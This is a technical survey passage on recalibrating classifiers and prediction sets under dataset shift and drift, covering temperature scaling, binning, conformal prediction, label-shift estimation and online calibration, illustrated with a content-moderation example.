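A Bayesian can reply that the fault lies in assuming that one of the candidates is true, not in Bayes' rule. Posterior weights compare the candidates under that assumption, and a user who has reason to doubt it should test it. The statistician George Box recommended checking whether the observed data would be surprising under the whole model, including the prior. If they would be, the user should expand the model and start again. Dawid expected users of a diagnostic program to do much the same.

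The check works well for the fair coin. Getting 50 heads in 100 flips is more than four standard deviations from what either candidate predicts, so the candidates fail the check at about the time the mixture becomes overconfident. The regression model fails even more clearly, because of its 30-nat lead over the closest member. Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as partly a check of this kind, since it lowers the learning rate when the posterior stays spread over conflicting candidates for longer than expected under the model.

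The check has to compare forecasts with outcomes, since a concentrated posterior is no evidence that the class contains a correct candidate. A failed check does not identify the missing candidate, so the user has to think of one. The error bound for the expanded class covers only forecasts made after the expansion.

Testing the Bayesian neural networks on data like the training data could not have revealed the problem, because the parameters for the black corners do not affect any prediction on such data. Only images with brighter corners can expose it, and labels for those images would also provide the first evidence for updating those parameters by Bayes' rule.

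## Recalibrating a frozen model with labelled or unlabelled deployment data

Developers often recalibrate a model before releasing it, but a correction fitted to the original data may stop working after a shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, different scanners, and sketches in place of photographs. It compared ten ways of correcting the outputs, none of which used data from the new setting.

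Adding some unrelated images of textures to the data used to fit the correction gave the best results for single models after a shift. The researchers labelled each of these images as equally likely to belong to every class. Even temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, then did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. But a single parameter cannot lower confidence only on unfamiliar images, and calibration on the original kind of image sometimes got worse.

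The degradation can be large. In Living-17, one of the eight tasks, the model has to recognise animals after the breeds in the images have changed. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, built sets of possible labels so that 90% of the sets contained the right animal on the original breeds, but only 68% did on the new breeds.

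### Why a correction can need few labels

Recalibration only has to map each score, such as 60%, to the share of deployment posts with that score that are unsafe. That share exists whether the deployment data changed through label shift, covariate shift or a new rule about what counts as unsafe. A team can therefore estimate the map from labelled deployment posts without needing a model class that contains the true distribution.

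In the moderation example, the map has only two values, one for each score. After label shift, a random sample of 400 labelled posts would include about 110 scored at 60% and 290 scored at 10%. The estimated shares of unsafe posts in the two groups, 76% and 19%, would have standard errors of about 4 and 2 percentage points. If the platform had rewritten its rules instead, the same method would estimate the new shares, 75% and 25%.

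Real models output so many different scores that few labelled posts share the same one. An engineer can either assume a simple formula for the map from scores to probabilities or group similar scores into bins. Either kind of map may leave some subgroups miscalibrated, and the engineer has to refit it if the data keep changing.

### Temperature scaling and bias terms

Temperature scaling divides a model's log odds by a single number, the temperature T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a score of 90% becomes 75%. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Engineers normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*).

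Temperature scaling cannot properly correct a change in the event rate. After label shift, the 60% score should become 76%, which requires a temperature of 0.35, while the 10% score should become 19%, which requires 1.54. The best single temperature is about 1.45. It raises the 10% score to 18% but moves the 60% score the wrong way, to 57%, and removes only about half of the extra log loss. Adding a constant to the log odds, called a bias term, removes all of it. The Bayes' rule correction described earlier multiplies the odds of every score by 2.154, so the constant is ln 2.154 = 0.767.

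Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, similarly found that temperature scaling was often ineffective for language models that sort texts into classes. Combining a temperature with a bias term for each class worked much better. They suggest that much of the miscalibration came from incorrect class frequencies implicit in the models' predictions.

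The table shows their results for a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Each figure is the model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the base rates, so a figure above 1 means the model predicted worse than it would have by ignoring the text. The number of labelled examples is in brackets.

| Task | Original model | Temperature and bias, few labels | Temperature and bias, many labels | Fine-tuning and temperature, many labels |
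| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 0.80 | 0.80 (32) | 0.78 (512) | 0.33 (512) |
| News articles, 4 classes | 1.49 | 0.57 (32) | 0.55 (512) | 0.20 (512) |
| Encyclopedia articles, 14 classes | 2.01 | 0.38 (56) | 0.34 (896) | 0.02 (896) |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 classes | 1.09 | 0.57 (80) | 0.53 (1,280) | 0.34 (1,280) |
| Banking queries, 77 classes | 2.24 | 0.60 (154) | 0.48 (2,464) | 0.11 (2,464) |

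On four of the five tasks, the smallest labelled sets gave most of the improvement, and sixteen times as many labels added little. The information in the scores limits any further improvement. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, gave much larger improvements with the larger sets, but it also made the model overconfident, so it needed a temperature correction.

A correction fitted to very few labels can also do harm. On film reviews, a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, started with a good figure of 0.32. Fitting a temperature and bias to 32 labels worsened it to 0.43, while fitting them to 512 improved it to 0.20. Estienne and colleagues warn that the corrected probabilities are likely to get worse if the user later changes the prompt.

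### Binning, and checking the result

Histogram binning divides the model's scores into bins and, for each bin, outputs the share of its labelled examples in which the event happened. It assumes no formula relating scores to probabilities. With k labels in a bin, the share has a standard error of at most 0.5/√k. Reducing that error to five percentage points can take 100 labels per bin, or 1,000 labels for ten bins.

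Kumar and colleagues compare this with scaling methods, which fit a formula with a few parameters, and with scaling-binning, which combines the two. They define calibration error as the root mean square gap between the output and the true frequency at that output. The table gives the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between the figures are meaningful.

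| Method | Labels needed | For ε = 0.05 and B = 20 | Can a user measure the remaining error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | 1/ε² | 400 | Only a lower limit |
| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 8,000 | Yes |
| Scaling-binning | 1/ε² + B | 420 | Yes |

Scaling is hard to check because it produces a continuous range of outputs, almost all of them different. An auditor has to group them into bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. If the true frequency is ten points higher than stated for half of the outputs between 30% and 40%, and ten points lower for the other half, the bin's average looks exactly right. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any choice of bins, this can hide a calibration error of 0.49. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 15 bins put a recalibrated model's error at about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

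Scaling-binning avoids this by limiting the number of different outputs:

1. Fit a simple formula to one part of the labelled data.
2. Use a second part to choose bins that each contain the same number of fitted values.
3. Use a third part to calculate the average fitted value in each bin, and output that average for every score in the bin.

The last step averages fitted values instead of yes/no labels, which vary much more. If the fitted values in a bin are spread evenly between 30% and 40%, their standard deviation is 2.9 points, compared with about 48 for the labels. Averaging labels would take about 270 times as many examples to be equally precise. With 100 bins, scaling-binning had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning on a set of small photographs, and about a fifth of the error on ImageNet. However, if no version of the formula fits the true map well, more labels will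 not fix the resulting error.

Measuring the remaining error also takes care, because chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed rates. If a perfectly calibrated model outputs probabilities close to 20%, and an auditor sorts them into ten bins of 40 labelled examples each, the output and the observed share of positives in a bin will typically differ by about six percentage points. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for this. The number of labels it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number needed for the usual estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins.

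### Choosing the number of bins

Fewer bins make each average more reliable but erase more of the differences between scores. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, combine both effects in one measure, the mean squared gap between the corrected output and the true frequency at the original score. For n labels and B bins with equal numbers of examples, they prove that this error is at most of order

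B/n + 1/B²,

apart from logarithms. The first term comes from noise in the averages and the second from lost detail. The proof assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises and that it has no sudden jumps.

Taken literally, the expression is smallest when B³ = 2n, so the best number of bins grows with the cube root of n. Sun and colleagues use the rule B = n^(1/3) in their experiments, which gives about 5 bins for 100 labels and 10 for 1,000. In simulations, the error changed little around the best number of bins, so a rough choice is good enough. With the best number, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3), so eight times as many labels reduce it by a factor of four. A formula with a few parameters can achieve the faster rate of 1/n, but only if it can represent the true map.

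### Carrying a correction over to a new event rate

For label shift, Sun and colleagues propose a two-stage method that uses deployment data only to estimate the new event rate. The first stage fits the bins on plentiful labelled data from the original setting. The second estimates the new rate from a small labelled deployment sample and adjusts the odds of every output by Bayes' rule. The deployment sample needed to reach a mean squared error of ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(3/2) for bins fitted from scratch.

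They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 labelled examples from the original setting, where the event happened half the time, and 100 from deployment, where it happened 10% of the time. The classifier was badly underconfident, with log odds a quarter of what they should have been. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the corrected output and the true probability.

| Correction | Typical gap (percentage points) |
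| --- | --- |
| Bins from the 1,000 original examples | 14 |
| Bins from the 100 deployment examples | 23 |
| New event rate only | 16 |
| Original bins, then new event rate | 6 |

Fitting bins to the deployment data alone gave the worst result, even though the outputs were fairly well calibrated. With about five bins, the top one covers roughly a fifth of the examples, and about half of those are events. Every example in that bin therefore gets an output near 50%, while most of the true probabilities are close to 0 or 100%.

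The formal guarantee for the two-stage method is far more conservative than this result, requiring at least about 1,560 deployment labels at 95% confidence and an event rate of 10%.

In the moderation example, the model is already calibrated on the training distribution, so the team only needs to estimate the event rate in deployment. With 100 labelled posts, it could estimate a rate of 35% to within about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence, and with 1,000 posts to within about 3. The uncertainty in this estimate carries over to every corrected score.

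| Labelled posts | Estimated unsafe rate | Constant added to the log odds | Corrected 60% score | Corrected 10% score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 26–44% | 0.32–1.16 | 67–83% | 13–26% |
| 1,000 | 32–38% | 0.63–0.90 | 74–79% | 17–21% |
| No limit | 35% | 0.767 | 76% | 19% |

Correcting the model with just 100 labels reduces the average extra log loss from 0.045 nats per post to about 0.004. But decisions near a threshold may need more labels. Reviewers in the example should check every post with more than a 15% chance of being unsafe. That includes posts the model scores at 10%, because their actual chance is above 15%. With 100 labels, about one sample in twelve would put the corrected score for these posts below 15%, and reviewers would skip them. With 1,000 labels, this would almost never happen.

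### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In its simplest form, the set includes every label whose probability under the model is at least some threshold, which the engineer chooses using labelled examples. For 90% coverage with n examples, this is the highest threshold at which the sets contain the right label for at least 0.9(n + 1) examples, which is 91 out of 100 or 901 out of 1,000.

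The guarantee holds whatever the model's accuracy or the distribution of the data, as long as the labelled examples and the new ones come from the same distribution. A poor model produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, so the coverage of any particular threshold can be higher or lower. If the scores have no ties, the true coverage after calibrating on 100 examples is between about 84% and 95% for 95% of calibration samples. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to about 88–92%.

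After a shift, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the threshold for the moderation model is 30%, so posts scored 60% get the set "safe or unsafe" and posts scored 10% get only "safe". On the training distribution, these sets contain the right answer for 92% of posts. That average falls to 86% under label shift and 80% after the change of rules. The sets always contain the right answer for safe posts, but under label shift they contain it for only 60% of unsafe ones.

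Yilmaz and Heckel report larger drops in coverage on images. They calibrated for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Coverage fell to 64% for one method and to 38% for two others that produce smaller prediction sets. Recalibrating with new labels from deployment would restore the guarantee, and coverage would vary as much as before for a given number of labelled examples.

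### Intervals from twenty observations

A team with only a few deployment observations may want to estimate a summary figure, such as the share of posts that trigger an alert, and know how uncertain the estimate is. A common tool is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and measures how much the figure varies. This can fail badly when the original sample is small. If 5% of posts trigger an alert, 36% of samples of 20 posts contain no alerts, and the bootstrap then gives an estimate of zero with no uncertainty.

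*Frozen Priors, Fluid Forecasts* (Ruiz-Mazo and Garg, ICLR 2026) adds information from a frozen pretrained generative model by blending the observations with the model's samples to forecast future data. To measure uncertainty, the method simulates many possible futures from the blended forecast, adding each simulated observation to the data before drawing the next. The spread of the resulting figures gives the interval. This is a martingale posterior, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes as turning uncertainty about parameters into uncertainty about data not yet seen.

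Suppose the frozen model generates unsafe posts 20% of the time, and its prediction is given the weight of 20 observations. After 20 real posts, 7 of them unsafe, the blended forecast is (20 × 0.20 + 7) / 40 = 27.5%. Simulating future posts from the blend gives a 95% interval of about 15–42% for the long-run rate, which includes the true rate of 35%. For a yes/no event, this is the same as updating a beta prior. The blend has the martingale property by construction, unlike the language models that failed the test described earlier.

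Ruiz-Mazo and Garg report coverage of about 90% with 20 samples and the language model GPT-2, compared with 37% for the bootstrap. The method works for averages over the data, including mean scores, alert rates and log loss. It needs only samples from the model, not its probabilities.

The intervals depend on how much weight the frozen model gets. If it counted as 200 observations in the example above, the interval would be about 16–27% and would miss the true rate. Ruiz-Mazo and Garg set this weight with a rule that balances random variation in a small sample against the mismatch between model and data. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) stresses that no single forecast is correct for a martingale posterior unless the user fully knows how the data are generated. In its example, a forecast that mostly repeats earlier observations leaves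 little uncertainty except near the boundary between classes, while one that assumes almost no prior knowledge leaves high uncertainty wherever data are scarce.

### Unlabelled data under label shift

Label shift changes the mix of scores in a predictable way, so a team can estimate the new event rate without deployment labels. In training, 60% of unsafe posts and 10% of safe ones had a score of 60%. If a fraction r of deployment posts is unsafe, the share of posts with that score should be 0.60r + 0.10(1 − r), or 0.10 + 0.50r. If the observed share is 27.5%, the estimate of r is 35%.

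With 1,000 unlabelled posts, the standard error of the estimated rate is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 labelled posts, so it takes about 3.5 unlabelled posts to replace one labelled post. With a weaker classifier that flagged 40% of unsafe posts and 20% of safe ones, it would take about 22. If the classifier flagged safe and unsafe posts equally often, the mix of scores would provide no information about the rate.

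With more than two classes, the same calculation uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for each true class. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues compare this with a maximum likelihood method, which finds the class rates that make the observed scores most probable. Both methods need an invertible confusion matrix, meaning that no class's pattern of predictions is a combination of the other classes' patterns. In their experiments, the likelihood method had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the difference to the information lost when a confusion matrix reduces each set of scores to a predicted class.

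The likelihood method also relies on calibrated scores. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts classifies 80% of each correctly but assigns 90% confidence to every prediction. If the unsafe rate falls to 35%, the method will estimate it at about 39%, and more unlabelled posts will not correct the error. Garg and colleagues derive a similar example in which the error is proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration. A team should therefore first recalibrate on labelled data from the original setting.

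Once a team has estimated the new class rates, it can also estimate the frozen model's calibration error. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski et al., 2023) does this by weighting each labelled example from the original setting by its class's new rate divided by its old one. Each unsafe training post then counts as 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 posts, and each safe one as 0.65/0.80 = 0.81. Of every 100 training posts, 12 unsafe and 8 safe ones had a score of 60%, and after weighting they count as 21 and 6.5. The corrected share of unsafe posts at that score is therefore 21/27.5 = 76%. Repeating this for the other score gives an expected calibration error of 0.11, the same as before. In tests on image datasets, the estimates were reliable across network sizes and amounts of shift, and they improved when the researchers supplied the true class rates.

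Unlabelled data can sometimes correct overconfidence too. Language models tend to be well calibrated before the further training that turns them into assistants. Luo and colleagues set the temperature so that the assistant's confidence matches that of the original pretrained model, using only questions that both models answer the same way. On the other questions, the pretrained model's confidence refers to a different answer, and including them can make the temperature far too high.

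This approach reduced the expected calibration error of a 12-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 3 on the MMLU exam questions from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels did slightly worse, at 9.8%, perhaps because it fitted a separate temperature for each of 57 subjects from limited data. The first approach assumes that the pretrained model is calibrated on the deployment questions, which may not be true after a distribution shift.

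### Weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, labels from the original setting remain valid, because only the mix of inputs has changed. Importance weighting gives each original example a weight equal to its input's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. Unlabelled deployment data are enough to estimate these weights.

The simplest moderation model outputs 20% for every post. If the share of posts with suspicious wording rises from 20% to 50%, each suspicious training post gets a weight of 2.5 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.625. Of 100 training posts, 12 suspicious and 8 ordinary ones were unsafe. Their weights add up to 12 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.625 = 35 out of a total of 100, so the corrected output is 35%.

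Unequal weights make the estimate noisier because a few examples have a large influence on it. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Share of suspicious posts in training | Share in deployment | Weight of a suspicious post | Effective size of 1,000 training posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
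| 20% | 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 40 |

In the last row, only about ten of the 1,000 labelled posts have suspicious wording, and they have to represent half of the deployment data. Collecting more unlabelled posts makes the weights more accurate but does not raise the effective sample size. If a kind of post never appeared in training, reweighting cannot make up for the missing labels.

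Estimating the weights is easy for a single yes/no feature and much harder for whole texts or images. Yilmaz and Heckel argue that covariate shift is not even well defined for complex image datasets. To calibrate their prediction sets, they instead compare the classifier's confidence on old and new images. If 10% of the new images but only 3% of the old ones have a top score below some level, they recalibrate on the old images for 97% coverage instead of 90%. The full method also makes a second estimate in the opposite direction and uses the more cautious of the two. This almost closed the coverage gap on several natural shifts of ImageNet and related datasets, and they prove that it works for a simple model of a shift. They also point out that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data.

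### When the relation between input and answer changes

All of these methods for unlabelled data fail in the earlier example of concept shift, where the platform changes its rules but the mix of scores stays the same. The label-shift formula still gives an unsafe rate of (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 20%, the importance weights are all 1, and the classifier's confidence is unchanged. Each method would leave the scores at 60% and 10%, although the true rates are now 75% and 25%.

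A team can detect the error with only a few labels. Each labelled post provides an average of 0.084 nats of evidence for the new rates over the old ones, so about 55 labelled posts would move even odds to 99 to 1. That calculation assumes the team suspects those particular rates. A team with no specific alternative could label 100 posts that the model scored at 10%. If nothing had changed, about 10 of them would be unsafe, with a standard error of 3, so finding 25 would be clear evidence of a problem. The team could not tell from that count which kind of shift had occurred, since label shift would produce about 19. But it could still replace the 10% score with the observed rate, whatever the cause.

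## Calibration when the data keep changing or follow no known model

Most of the methods described so far assume that deployment data settle into a fixed pattern, such as a 35% rate of unsafe posts. But the rate may keep changing, and people who write unsafe posts may change their wording in response to moderation. A forecaster can still be calibrated under these conditions, even if an opponent chooses the sequence of data. Stronger guarantees are possible if the data change only slowly or occasionally. The methods for changing data all need the correct answer soon after each forecast.

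### Calibrated forecasts on any sequence

As in Oakes's argument, an opponent who can work out the next forecast can keep the forecasts miscalibrated, here by always choosing the outcome that the forecaster considers less likely. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing partly at random, provided the opponent has to fix each outcome before seeing the forecast. Even if the opponent sees all past forecasts and outcomes, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

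In Hart's own short proof, the forecaster uses N evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If they knew the opponent's strategy, they could calculate the true probability of the next event and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average calibration error, and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) after T rounds. With T = N³ the two add up to 1/N. The minimax theorem for finite two-player games implies that some randomised strategy achieves the same bound against every opponent. Reducing the average error to five points therefore takes at most 8,000 rounds, and reducing it to one point takes at most a million. By comparison, if the rate were fixed at 35%, the frequency among 58 labelled posts would have an average error of five points.

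The minimax argument does not say what the strategy is. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives an explicit one:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 100% into m equal intervals, use their midpoints as the possible forecasts, and record how often the event follows each one.
2. If some midpoint's observed frequency lies inside its interval, or if a midpoint is still unused, forecast that midpoint.
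3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints where the event has been too frequent after the lower one and too rare after the upper one, and choose between them at random.

Such a pair always exists in the third case, because the event cannot be too rare for the lowest interval or too frequent for the highest.

Suppose 16 of the 40 posts forecast at 25% were unsafe, and 10 of the 40 forecast at 35%. The two intervals meet at 30%. At that rate, each group would have 12 unsafe posts, so the lower forecast has an excess of 4 and the upper one a shortfall of 2. For the next post, the forecaster picks 25% with probability 2/6 and 35% with probability 4/6. An unsafe post then adds 0.7 to the excess or takes 0.7 off the shortfall. Weighted by the size of each gap, these two effects cancel on average (4 × 2/6 = 2 × 4/6), and the same is true for a safe post.

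The sum of the squared gaps therefore grows by at most 1 per round on average, which limits the m gaps to a total of about √(mT). The width of the intervals adds another T/(2m). Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* that m ≈ T^(1/3) best balances these two terms, giving a total error of order T^(2/3).

### The best known rates

Total calibration error is the sum, over each forecast value used, of the absolute difference between the number of events that occurred and the number the forecast implied. For more than two decades, the best upper bound on this error over T forecasts was T^(2/3), and the only lower bound was √T, the error that chance alone produces with a fair coin. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) raised the lower bound to T^0.528.

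Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved both bounds in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They proved that some exponent below 2/3 is achievable, without calculating it, and raised the lower bound to T^0.54389. The lower bound holds even if the opponent ignores the forecasts. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. The table leaves out constants, so only the ratios between the totals are meaningful.

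| Growth of total error | Status | Total after a million rounds | Increase in rounds that halves the average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T^(2/3) | Achievable (1998) | 10,000 | 8 times |
| T^0.6629 | Achievable (2026) | 9,500 | 7.8 times |
| T^0.5439 | No forecaster can do better (2024) | 1,800 | 4.6 times |

The improvements come from reusing old forecasts to cancel old errors. If more than 40% of the posts forecast at 40% have been unsafe, and the next post has a true probability of 30%, then forecasting 40% again reduces the imbalance. Dagan and colleagues model this as a game on a row of cells. One player picks an empty cell, and the other fills it with a plus or a minus and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The signs left at the end correspond to errors the forecaster could not cancel. A strategy that leaves few enough signs yields a forecaster with an exponent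 below 2/3.

These gains are not yet practical. Zhang's forecaster, the first efficient one below T^(2/3), takes on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 10,000 posts.

Weaker calibration requirements allow faster rates. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) settles the rate at √T for smooth calibration error, which lets errors at nearly equal forecasts cancel. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that if users tolerate a fixed average error, the excess over it shrinks as 1/√T, the best possible rate in general. They also show that a forecaster does not need to randomise if it may state a narrow interval instead of a single number.

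### Keeping the model's information

Foster's procedure does not use the posts. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that calibration therefore cannot distinguish an expert from a forecaster who knows nothing about the data.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event occurs when that forecast is given. The refinement part is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same forecast, which is low when the forecaster separates cases where the event occurs from those where it doesn't. The scores for the moderation model after label shift are as follows.

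| Forecasts | Refinement | Calibration | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 35% | 0.228 | 0 | 0.228 |
| Original scores of 10% and 60% | 0.163 | 0.014 | 0.176 |
| Corrected scores of 19% and 76% | 0.163 | 0 | 0.163 |

The miscalibrated model is much better than the calibrated base rate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to remove the model's calibration error without losing the sorting. The rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event among earlier cases with the same forecast. If 85 of the 110 posts scored at 60% so far were unsafe, the next such post gets 77%.

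After t rounds, the new Brier score exceeds the old refinement score by at most S(ln t + 1)/t on any sequence of yes/no outcomes, where S is the number of different scores the original model gives. With two scores, this bound guarantees an improvement over the original model only after about 1,200 posts. If the rate of "yes" outcomes at each score is fixed, the new forecasts have a lower expected Brier score than the original model after about 110 posts.

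The guarantee compares the new forecasts with frequencies over the whole run. If the share of unsafe posts at a given score keeps rising, the average of past outcomes lags behind it, but the bound still holds. The new forecasts also may not be calibrated, although Foster and Hart prove that a randomised version is calibrated.

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update a simple formula instead. Platt scaling multiplies the model's log odds by a number a and adds a constant b, much like the temperature and bias corrections in the previous section. The online version adjusts a and b after every label. For scores between 1% and 99%, its total log loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed pair by at most

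2(e^B + 10B) ln T + 1 nats,

where B limits the size of the pairs, with a² + b² ≤ B² and B at least 1. The correction for label shift has a = 1 and b = 0.767, so B must be at least 1.26. Over 10,000 posts the bound is then about 300 nats, compared with 450 nats of extra loss for the uncorrected model. This is very cautious, since fitting two parameters to steady data usually adds about ln T, or 9 nats.

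In one simulation, the event rate fell from 95% to 5% over 6,000 rounds, and online Platt scaling adapted well while the original model became steadily worse. In another, the inputs drifted until the model's predictions were the reverse of the truth, and the method learned a negative value of a, which flipped the predictions. At an intermediate stage of the drift, no Platt formula fitted well, and the method could only make the forecasts less confident. Gupta and Ramdas therefore group the corrected forecasts into ten bins and apply calibeating to them. With a randomised rule inside the bins, the resulting forecasts are calibrated on any sequence.

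### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal prediction sets lose their coverage guarantee after a shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, restore it in the long run by adjusting the nominal miss rate, which determines the size of the sets. If α is the target miss rate and αₜ the nominal rate in round t, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

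where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Once the nominal rate falls below zero, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, and above 100% it is empty and must miss. The nominal rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which forces hits and misses into balance. After T rounds, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

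(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data. Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, this is 18 points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000.

A larger step tightens this bound but makes individual sets less reliable. Suppose the correct nominal rate drifts by 0.01 points per round, and changing the nominal rate by one point changes the true miss rate by one point. The next table gives the resulting errors in percentage points.

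| Step size γ | Rounds to halve an initial error | Random error | Lag behind the drift | Combined error in a typical round | Bound on the long-run gap after 10,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 350 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.005 | 140 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.014 | 49 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Gibbs and Candès derive a step size of √(2 × average change per round), which is √0.0002 ≈ 0.014 here. At this step size, their theorem guarantees only that the typical error is at most about 16 points, while the error in the table is 2.6. Step sizes between 0.005 and 0.014 work about equally well.

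With a step size of 0.005, coverage stayed close to 90% on forecasts of stock volatility and of county vote totals in the 2020 US election. With a fixed nominal rate, coverage fell well below 90% for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis and whenever the election data moved to a new time zone.

Long-run coverage can be as uninformative as calibration. A method that returns every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise has exactly 90% coverage.

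### How far back to look under drift

When a rate drifts, older labels reduce the noise in an estimate but bias it towards the past. Suppose the rate p moves by Δ per post in one direction, and the forecast is the frequency among the last k labelled posts. Those posts are about k/2 rounds old on average, so

expected squared error ≈ p(1 − p)/k + (Δk/2)².

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window,

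k = (2p(1 − p)/Δ²)^(1/3).

| Posts over which the rate rises from 20% to 35% | Drift per post (points) | Best window near 35% | Typical error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 0.001 | 1,660 | 1.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | 360 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 77 | 6.7 |

Drift that is ten times faster shortens the best window by a factor of 4.6 and roughly doubles the error. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) gives the same scaling, with a window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3), and notes that no method can improve on that order if only the speed of the drift is known. (Someone who knew that the rate followed a straight line could fit the slope and do better.)

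Collecting data for longer therefore stops helping. At a drift of 0.01 points per post, the forecast is never more accurate than one based on about 240 labels from a steady source, even after a million posts. Accuracy then depends on how often the team labels. If it labels only one post in ten, the rate moves ten times as far between labels, and the typical error rises from 3.1 to 6.7 points.

Language models discount old coin flips, which has a similar effect to using a short window. Their discount of 0.88 per flip would suit a rate that moves by one percentage point with every flip.

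The speed of the drift is usually unknown. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that the bias cannot be estimated directly from the data, because each moment provides only one observation. But a user can compare windows of different lengths. If 35% of the last 400 posts were unsafe but only 25% of the last 1,600, the difference is more than four standard errors, so the longer window is out of date. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method that uses the data to choose a window, and proves that the method's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. When there is no drift, the method does nearly as well as using all the data.

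### Sudden changes and fixed share

Some sources are steady for long periods and then change abruptly, and an ordinary Bayesian mixture adapts slowly to such changes. Suppose its candidates are 20% and 35%, and the true rate is 20% for 10,000 posts before jumping to 35%. At the time of the jump, the mixture has about 542 nats of evidence against the 35% candidate. Each later post offsets 0.061 nats of that on average, so the mixture takes about 8,900 posts to return to even odds.

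Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solve this with a small change called fixed share. After each update by Bayes' rule, the forecaster takes a fraction s of every candidate's weight and divides the total equally among all the candidates. Setting s = 0 gives the ordinary mixture (*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, 2008). With two candidates and s = 1/20,000, no weight can fall below 1/40,000, so the forecaster needs at most about 174 posts on average to return to even odds after the jump.

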